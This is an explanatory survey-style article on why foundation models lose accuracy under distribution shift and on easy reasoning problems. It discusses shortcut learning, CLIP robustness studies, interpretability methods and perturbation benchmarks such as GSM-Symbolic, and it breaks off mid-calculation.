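# Why foundation models break under distribution shift and on easy reasoning problems: the evidence and the proposed internal explanations

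## Distribution shift, reasoning failures and what counts as an internal explanation

Foundation models are large neural networks trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. They include language models, the best-known kind, and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. These models are usually accurate on inputs that resemble their training data, but they can lose accuracy when the inputs change in a way that should not matter, and they sometimes incorrectly answer questions that most people find easy. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use.

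Drawings are a well-studied case of distribution shift. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet Sketch contains drawings of the same kinds of object. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) compares two models that both label 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. On the drawings, a ResNet50, the older kind of network, scores 35 percentage points below CLIP, a foundation model that OpenAI trained on images and text, so the ResNet50 misses many objects in drawings that it recognises in photographs. *O3SLM* (Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that large vision-language models, which are newer, also struggle to interpret hand-drawn sketches.

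Language models have a comparable problem with arithmetic. A model may solve a word problem about apples but get it wrong when the apples become elephants and the numbers stay the same. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports poor generalisation across irrelevant noun swaps like this. However, *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested ten language models on mathematics problems in several languages and found that changing the names of people or items lowered accuracy only slightly. Changing the numbers lowered it much more, especially when irrelevant sentences were also added. With both changes, every model except the strongest, Gemini 3.0 Pro, lost at least 6.5 points.

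### Kinds of distribution shift

Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training is mostly *self-supervised*, meaning that the targets come from the data itself (the next word of a text, for example) rather than from human labels.

To define distribution shift, let *x* be an input and *y* its right answer. Let p be the probabilities in the training data and q the probabilities in use. The joint probability of an input and its answer splits in two ways:

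$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

A shift is any difference between p(x, y) and q(x, y). The standard kinds, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out compactly, each change one factor and hold its partner fixed:

- **Covariate shift** changes p(x) and keeps p(y | x). Drawings replace photographs, but a drawn dog still counts as a dog.
- **Label shift** (also called prior probability shift) changes p(y) and keeps p(x | y). In an epidemic more patients have the disease, while the disease causes the same symptoms as before.
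- **Concept shift** changes p(y | x) and keeps p(x). People go on asking who the prime minister is, and after an election the right answer is different.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists a finer division, sub-population shift, where the same groups appear in new proportions. The kinds of shift can overlap. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input completely determines the label.

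The text of a mathematics problem fixes its answer, so rewording the problem or changing its numbers can alter p(x) but never p(y | x). A model that had learned the right relation between problems and answers for all problems would lose no accuracy from such a change. When a model loses accuracy, it must have learned, or at least be applying, a relation that matches the right one on familiar problems but differs from it on others.

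It is often unclear which training distribution to compare a foundation model's inputs against. Bommasani and colleagues describe a model that predicts poverty from satellite images. It is pretrained on unlabelled images from around the world, trained further on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then used in Malawi. The pretraining data covers Malawi, but the labelled data does not. A claim that inputs are "out of distribution" therefore needs to specify which data they differ from, and in what respect.

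The broad pretraining also helps. CLIP's lead on drawings is one of several results in which foundation models held up better than the models they replaced, and by more than their ordinary accuracy would predict (this surplus is called *effective robustness*). But according to the same survey, CLIP did much worse on satellite images, and misleading correlations in the training data would probably remain a problem. An explanation therefore has to account for why fairly robust models fail on particular changes.

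### Shortcuts

A common explanation is that the model learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, while moons were smaller and always appeared at the top left or bottom right. At least three features therefore predicted the right label: the shape, the number of white pixels, and the location.

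New pictures made in the same way cannot distinguish these rules, because all three still work on them. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the location rule.

They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The definition depends on what people intended the model to learn. Nothing in the star and moon pictures indicates that the intended rule is shape rather than location.

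Real datasets contain the same kind of opportunity. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. Another classifier appeared to detect pneumonia from X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differs between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove such opportunities, because the regularities are often real, as with cows grazing on grass.

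### When an easy question is a shifted input

A puzzle can be easy for people and still be unlike anything common in a model's training data. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) tested models on such puzzles by altering problems from the cognitive reflection test, which psychologists designed to invite a quick wrong answer. In one original problem, workers make products together, so the output depends on how many workers there are; in the altered version, people walk together, and the distance they cover does not depend on how many there are. Human participants found the altered problems easier, but on the altered versions GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 33.3%, and Gemini 1.5's from 94.7% to 19.3%.

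Those models are now old, but newer models still make the same error. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave elementary questions to 18 current models and sorted their errors by cause. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the changed detail. Most of the errors on easy questions therefore need another explanation.

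A model may fail because it lacks the computation a problem requires. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work on problems that must be solved in sequential steps, with more steps for larger inputs. A network with a fixed number of layers has too few for these problems once the input is large enough. If this is the cause, the model fails even when the wording is familiar, unless it can write out intermediate steps.

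A model may also have the computation but use it unreliably. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable under small variations. The failure can occur partway through a computation. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, Llama 2, an open model from 2023, reliably recalled the intermediate fact needed for a two-step question but often failed to apply it in the second step.

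The questions in the 2026 exam come in families of four close variants, and each model answered each variant six times. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. If the model lacked the ability, it should have made errors across the whole family. Chance doesn't fully explain the errors either, because different models tended to fail the *same* variant. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Something about that question's wording or picture affects whether models answer it correctly, even when they have the general ability.

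Claims that questions are easy for humans also need checking. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions that the question writers had already judged simple, and 80.3% of the individual answers were correct. The researchers dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, audited the rest for ambiguity, and kept 136, on which people scored 90.8%. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but over a larger set that included the variants.

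People and models also find different things hard. In the candidate set, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. An older study, *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024), found three problems that GPT-4 solved on four or five attempts and that no human participant solved. Without a human baseline, a list of "trivial" questions that models miss may partly reflect which questions its compilers felt confident about.

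### How a transformer produces an answer

Explaining a failure from the inside requires knowing roughly how the model works. Almost all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. The list for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*.

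Each layer has two parts. The *attention* sublayer moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, each head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then copies over a weighted mixture of their information. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer then transforms the information gathered at each token separately. Researchers have found that MLPs often supply stored facts.

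Both sublayers add their results to the existing hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, write the update for layer ℓ like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h′ is the hidden state after the attention sublayer adds its output. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, the final hidden state is a sum of contributions from every component, and a researcher can study each one. Information that an early layer adds can also stay in the sum without any later layer using it.

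After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Basic training uses the same probabilities. The network reads a huge quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Bommasani and colleagues observe that GPT-3 picked up simple arithmetic from next-word prediction alone. This training rewards whatever improves the prediction, whether or not it is a general method of adding.

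A model makes only one pass through its layers for each new token. If it first writes a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, it makes a pass for each token in those steps and can use the results it has already written.

### Looking inside a network

An invented example shows what the main methods can establish. Suppose a small transformer reads a sentence about a ball and completes the phrase "The ball is now with". In its training text, the person named last nearly always ended up with the ball, as in "Ann gives the ball to Ben". The transformer correctly answers "Ben" for that sentence, but it also answers "Ann" for "Ben gets the ball from Ann", which is wrong.

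A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read information from hidden states. Here, a researcher would collect hidden states from many sentences, label each with the true holder of the ball, and train the probe to predict that label. If the probe outputs "Ben" for a sentence that the network gets wrong, the hidden states contain information about the true holder that the network's answer doesn't reflect.

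A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network *uses* the information. As Barez and colleagues explain, later layers may not use it, or the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with it. (If every training sentence for the probe used "gives", the holder would always be the person named last, and the probe could learn the network's own shortcut.) A very flexible probe may even compute the property itself. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and measure its accuracy.

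*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information that one of its components carries. The researcher runs the network on "Ann gives the ball to Ben" and saves the output of one attention head at the final token. The researcher then runs the network on "Ben gets the ball from Ann" and replaces that head's output with the saved one. If the network's answer to who has the ball changes from Ann to Ben, the answer depends on something the head carries. Ben has the ball in both sentences, so a head that correctly tracked the holder would carry the same information both times, and the patch should change nothing. The change is therefore evidence against the idea that this head tracks the holder correctly. The researcher would need other pairs of sentences to tell whether the head carries the name that appears last or a misreading of "gets".

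*Ablation* switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network stops answering Ann once the head is off, the mistake depended on the head. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may supply the same information. Researchers call a set of components that carry out a computation together a *circuit*. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the circuit alone should reproduce that behaviour. Circuits rarely meet both criteria completely. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

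An *attribution graph* maps the computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are features, which are patterns in the network's activity that people can often label ("the name Ann"). Its links estimate how strongly each feature directly affected later features and the answer. To get features that people can read, researchers replace the MLP sublayers with an approximation, so the graph may leave out part of what the original network does. The usual method also holds the attention weights fixed when computing the links, so for the ball sentence, the graph could show "Ann" contributing to the answer "Ann", but not why the attention head attended to Ann.

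### Three levels of explanation

The question "Why did the model fail?" can be about what the training data rewarded, what the architecture makes hard, or what the trained network computes. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what a model does, why it does it (the causes in the data), and how its internal mechanisms do it.

The failure on stars and moons can be explained at every level. In the training pictures, location predicted the label as well as shape did. The network was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the picture, so it could learn to use location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have done so. The trained network did compute its label from location. These explanations are compatible. Similar cases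 occur in larger models. Song and colleagues trace the cognitive biases of language models, such as their sensitivity to the order of information, to human errors in the training text, to the rule that tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, and to later training on ratings from people who are themselves biased.

Evidence that a model lacked the right training data doesn't necessarily explain what happens inside it. Gupta and colleagues attribute models' trouble with sketches mainly to the lack of a large dataset that combines sketches, photographs and instructions, and they built one and trained a model on it. If such data improves a model, that supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show what earlier models did with a sketch. Those models may have extracted nothing useful, or they may have identified the right object and then lost that information before producing an answer.

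Claims about internal computation can likewise rest on output alone. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renamed the variables in advanced mathematics problems and attributes the resulting failures to fragile links between the new names and the quantities they stand for. As support, it reports that when the renaming had garbled a sentence, a model often repaired it and went back to the original variable names, though this was uncommon among the 80 solutions examined. This behavior fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a model that keeps track of the new names correctly and tends strongly to write the familiar ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the hidden states and intervening on them.

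## Image and vision-language models tested on shifted data

Image classifiers that score higher on ordinary photographs usually also score higher on shifted test sets, such as drawings or photographs taken from unusual angles. On a graph of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, models trained on ImageNet fall close to a single line. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. A high score on drawings is therefore weak evidence that a model handles the shift itself, because the model may just be a better classifier overall.

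Effective robustness takes out that general improvement. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, fit a curve β through a set of baseline models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

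Suppose baseline models that score 70% on photographs score 40% on drawings, and those that score 80% on photographs score 52% on drawings. A new model scores 80% on photographs and 60% on drawings, so its effective robustness is 60 − 52 = 8 points, even though it scores 20 points lower on drawings than on photographs. Positive effective robustness means that a model loses less accuracy than baseline models with the same score on photographs, but the loss can still be large.

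Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, show why a line might appear at all, using a much simpler case: a linear classifier that separates two noisy classes. For large datasets, its accuracy on test set *i* is approximately

$$\mathrm{acc}_i = \Phi\big(k\, s_i \cos(\theta_i, \theta)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the direction that separates the classes in the training data, θᵢ is the corresponding direction in the test set, and sᵢ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The factor *k* depends on matters such as the amount of training data and the training method. It is the same for both test sets, so it cancels:

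$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)} = \frac{s_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{s_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

More data of the same kind therefore moves a model along the line, while a different kind of data changes its slope. Real networks are far more complicated, but they behave similarly in this respect. When researchers train a model on a random subset of a dataset, accuracy falls and effective robustness stays about the same.

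### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was well above the line. One of its networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no ImageNet labels.

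OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. One of the shifted test sets was ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating ImageNet's collection process. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on it, and CLIP lost about 6.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its number of training images (400 million instead of about a million), the source of those images, its use of captions instead of class labels, and its loss. Comparing the finished models can't separate the effects of these differences, so Fang and colleagues trained new models that differed in fewer ways.

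To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one set of models on the images and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. When accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on standard test data, both sets followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

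They also kept the varied images but discarded nearly all the language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images from the YFCC collection without captions, then taught it classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

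The other candidate explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. Changing the prompts changed accuracy, but it improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of training images as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution explained almost all of CLIP's advantage.

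That may slightly understate the role of language. The caption experiment was small, and its best caption-trained model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers on controlled mixtures of image styles and found that CLIP consistently did better. The paper suggests that richer captions may explain the difference. But in these experiments too, both kinds of model became more robust as the images became more varied.

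Varied training data does not by itself make a model robust, however. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on six sources of web images, and no source was best on every shift. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on drawings, and images from Reddit gave the most effective robustness on objects in unusual positions. When they combined LAION, a large collection of web images, with YFCC, the resulting model's robustness fell between that of the models trained on each source separately. Doubling the total to 30 million images did not change this. Most of their training sets held at most 15 million images, so the result assumes that the linear relationship between accuracy on standard and shifted data stays the same at larger scales, for which they cite some evidence.

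CLIP does score higher on the shifted images, but how surprising this is depends on which dataset is used as the reference. ImageNet is the natural reference for a model trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on different data. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Shi and colleagues that used YFCC as a reference set in addition to ImageNet. Relative to YFCC, none of the models, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

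### Generalisation or exposure

Training data could explain CLIP's robustness to drawings in at least two ways. The network might learn the shape of a dog from a huge variety of photographs, well enough to recognise a drawn dog. Or the training set might contain many drawings.

An earlier study seemed to favour the first explanation, because CLIP still did well after researchers removed training images that closely resembled the test images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that this filter removed near-copies of the test images but left others in the same style. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 11 million, were *renditions*, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and the like.

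To separate the styles, they labelled 19,000 random images from a deduplicated version of LAION and 12,000 more from the standard test sets. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. A third label covered mixed and unclear cases. They then trained classifiers on the labels and set the thresholds so strictly that 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with most of the collection discarded. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several "drawing" tests contained photographs.

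They trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and measured average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because the model, method and number of images are the same. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. On most rendition tests, the model trained without renditions had only about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on an equal-sized random sample. That ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so there's little sign that more photographs alone would have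 fixed the problem. If the filter missed some drawings, they would have helped the model trained without renditions, and the true effect of removing renditions would be larger.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the apparent generalisation an illusion. That is mostly fair for drawings, but some of the generalisation was real. Models that started with more photographs in their training data needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so they had learned something from photographs that they could use on drawings. On shifts between kinds of photograph, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION.

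Kempf and colleagues show more precisely what kind of exposure helps. They trained CLIP on photographs plus chosen amounts of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles, then tested it on sketches of a fixed set of object classes. The model was 19.5% accurate when trained almost entirely on photographs. Adding every other style, but no images from the sketch collection, raised accuracy to 30.1%, and including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. The other styles therefore supplied a bit over 40% of the total gain.

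When sketches of some classes were added to the training data and the model was tested on sketches of others, accuracy fell to 28.1% rather than rising further. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a few classes, a model can learn that sketches belong to those classes and assign a sketch of anything else to one of them. To test this, they instead added sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. CLIP can apply what it learns about a style to new objects, but seeing that style in only some of the candidate classes can lower its accuracy. These models were small, with training sets of about half a million to 10 million images.

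### What robust models contain

Training data can affect a network's answers only through what the network learns. Crabbé and colleagues therefore looked for differences in what robust and non-robust networks had learned, comparing the last layer of the image encoder across 39 networks.

Many of the robust CLIP models had *outlier features*: a few of the numbers in the layer's output were far larger than the rest. A statistic called kurtosis detects them. For an output with *d* numbers h₁ to h_d, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

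$$K = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Kurtosis (K) is about 3 for normally distributed numbers and much higher when a few values are huge. It was near 3 for models trained only on ImageNet and for the caption-trained models from Fang and colleagues, which use CLIP's method but lack its robustness. When Crabbé and colleagues trained robust CLIP models further on ImageNet, kurtosis and robustness both dropped.

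Outlier features might therefore indicate whether a model is robust, and anyone can measure them without the shifted data, but this doesn't show that they cause robustness. The robust models had also seen larger and more varied datasets, and Crabbé and colleagues suggest that such data produces both outlier features and robustness. In their experiments, models given further ImageNet training also kept a significant part of their robustness after losing their outlier features, which is another reason to doubt that the features cause it. To show a causal role, a researcher would need to remove the features from a robust model and find that its accuracy on shifted images falls by more than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

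Comparing finished models is more useful for ruling out explanations. Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many human concepts, such as "flower" or "chequered", they could read from each direction in the layer's output. Robust CLIP models packed many unrelated concepts, often more than ten, into the same direction, and encoded more concepts overall than models trained on class labels. Encoding many concepts is not enough to make a model robust, because some of the caption-trained models encoded similarly many and were not robust. The large number of concepts seems to come from training on language.

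Kempf and colleagues' CLIP models correctly recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes they had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes, even though they had seen those classes in every other style. The researchers first attributed this to captions that named the style, which might teach the model to represent doodles separately from other styles. Removing those captions moved the final outputs for doodles closer to the outputs for other styles, but accuracy on the classes not seen as doodles fell to 0.7%.

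So they looked at the layers before the output. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer, treated the most important neurons for each class and style as a circuit, and compared the circuits. Doodles shared fewer neurons with the other styles, and their circuits were less similar (0.218 on a standard measure, against 0.268 among the others). The model may have learned a separate way of recognizing doodles, which would explain why knowledge from photographs didn't help with them. This explanation is plausible and better supported than one based on outputs alone. But the difference in circuits is modest and concerns only one style, and the experiment didn't test whether forcing the model to share circuits would improve recognition.

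### Failures that an average hides

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy on the line is often a product of pooling the shifted examples. The pattern can suggest that shortcuts rarely matter in practice, because a model that relied on them should gain accuracy on ordinary data and lose it on shifted data. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and searched the shifted data for examples that the models with the best ordinary accuracy got wrong. They found coherent groups of images on which the pattern broke down. Any search for failures will find some, but the coherence of these groups suggests a shared cause.

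The trend can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks were trained on coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. When many training labels were wrong, the networks with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted digits. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests are flawed because they leave out the changes that would make a shortcut harmful.

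Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, fail in similar cases. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on whether an image contains a named object, such as a car in a street scene. The objects are common, but in the difficult cases they are incidental to the scene or look unusual. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on ordinary cases to 65.1% on the hardest ones, and Gemini's fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest cases to 73.5% but cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases to 78.1%.

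It is less clear whether distribution shift causes these failures. Lin and colleagues chose the hardest cases by taking objects that two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both matched poorly to the image. This would also select small or half-hidden objects, which are hard to see however often they occur in training data. Using different models for the selection changed the results by only a couple of points, so the difficulty isn't specific to CLIP, but that doesn't show what causes it. Most of the ten models tested date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

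Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, go further towards a cause by editing the images. Suppose they erase the mouse from a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, then ask the model whether there is a mouse. The rest of the desk suggests that there is. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited picture. They define the model's *reliance* on scene context as the extra error on the first question compared with the control. The control matters because some models say yes to almost anything, and because the editing could confuse a model.

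They then predict a model's error in a new setting from its ordinary error E₀, its reliance R and the proportion *d* of questions there on which the context misleads:

$$\text{predicted error} = E_0 + R\,d$$

Which of two models is better can depend on how often the context misleads. In an invented example, model A has an ordinary error of 4% and a reliance of 30 points, while model B has an ordinary error of 8% and a reliance of 5 points. If the context misleads on 2% of questions, A is better, with a predicted error of 4.6% against B's 8.1%. If it misleads on 80%, B is better, with a predicted error of 12% against A's 28%.

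Real models behave this way. Across 18 open models, the ranking on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking on questions about objects that the scene suggested (a correlation of −0.15). Mohammad and Younis also tested the formula, with their choices fixed in advance. Picking a model by the formula instead of by ordinary error cut the error from 30.4% to 18.8% on new images from two collections. Contrary to their prediction, it made almost no difference on a third collection, COCO, because nearly every model already answered COCO's misleading questions correctly.

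They also measured how much misleading text pasted into an image changed the answers. Models that relied heavily on scene context did not tend to rely heavily on text. This fits the results from CLIP's training data, where each data source helped with some shifts and not others, and is a reason to distrust any single "robustness" score. Because each edit changes only one cue, the edits show that the cue affects the answer, which comparing scores on two datasets can't show. They don't show where in the network this happens.

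### Robot policies and the visual shortcut

The same problem appears in vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. People usually record the training data by repeating one task in one scene, so a cabinet in view nearly always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet".

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the difficulty with an inequality. Let *v* be the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action:

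$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image. If the instruction can be predicted from the image, the right side is close to zero, and a model trained on the data gains almost nothing by learning to read the instruction.

A model trained with the instructions hidden succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model given the instructions. In another set of tests, called LIBERO, it came close to or matched the model given instructions wherever each scene went with only one task. Where the same scene allowed several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model given instructions.

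They then trained on varied recordings of real robots. The model without instructions fitted these fairly well, with an average error (loss) of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. But it succeeded almost 0% of the time in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings. A developer who looked only at the training loss would have had little warning of this failure.

These experiments show that the data permits a visual shortcut, but not that ordinary training leads to one, because the failing model never received instructions. They therefore don't establish Lian and colleagues' broader claim that standard models often ignore their instructions. The full model could hardly have reached 97.4% on the ambiguous LIBERO scenes without using the instructions, though it may still have relied on the scene more than it should. When Lian and colleagues changed the training to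 reward actions that carry information about the instruction, the full model's success rate in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

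## Reasoning problems altered in ways that should not matter

Researchers can edit written problems as they do photographs, and it is easier to know how an edit to text affects the right answer. They keep a problem's logical structure, change its surface (the names, numbers or setting) and compare accuracy before and after. Such a change, whose effect on the right answer is known, is called a *perturbation*. If a model reliably solves the original but gets the altered version wrong, its method depends on something other than the structure.

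That inference holds only if the altered problem is no harder than the original and the difference in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. Much of the dispute over these studies is about whether they meet those conditions.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school math word problems that need only the four basic operations. Its questions are public, so models may have been trained on them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 new test sets of 100 questions each, and tested 25 models on them.

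They also made versions with extra clauses that require more calculation. One question is about a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longest version adds a rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, which changes the answer from $31 to $18.

Another set, called NoOp, adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

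| Model (2024 scores) | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two working clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers lowered these models' accuracy by between 0.1 and 5.9 points, with changes to the numbers having the larger effect. The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. Some models did no better even when shown eight worked solutions to the same question without the irrelevant clause.

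Some of the NoOp questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini excluded the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation. But ambiguity can't explain another case in which o1-preview reduced today's prices by 10% because the question said prices had been lower last year.

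In the 2026 *MGSM-Pro* tests, changing a problem's numbers while also adding irrelevant sentences still lowered the scores of nearly all the models, though the strongest models' scores fell less.

### Chance, harder variants and what a small drop means

A score on 100 questions is noisy. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 altered sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its score on the original questions was about 1.7 standard deviations above its average on the altered sets. It would score that high by chance on roughly one set in 25.

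Mirzadeh and colleagues used a significance test that treats the score on the originals as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that this score is also subject to sampling error, and that a test which accounts for this finds no significant difference. In an appendix to the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this result follows from the assumptions behind it, but they reject those assumptions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was on the high side of the scores on the altered sets. This agreement is weaker evidence of a real drop than 21 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the altered ones, all the models would tend to score higher on them.

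The original questions may have been easier, since the altered ones have more three-digit answers. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. If a problem takes four calculations and one mistake spoils the answer, this difference alone would lower the score by about 2.3 points. The model's score fell by 7.9 points, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop but probably not most of it.

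The paper also treats the spread between sets as a sign of fragility, since Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets differed by around 15 points. But suppose the model simply had an 82.1% chance of getting each question right. The standard deviation would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.821 \times 0.179}{100}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points,}$$

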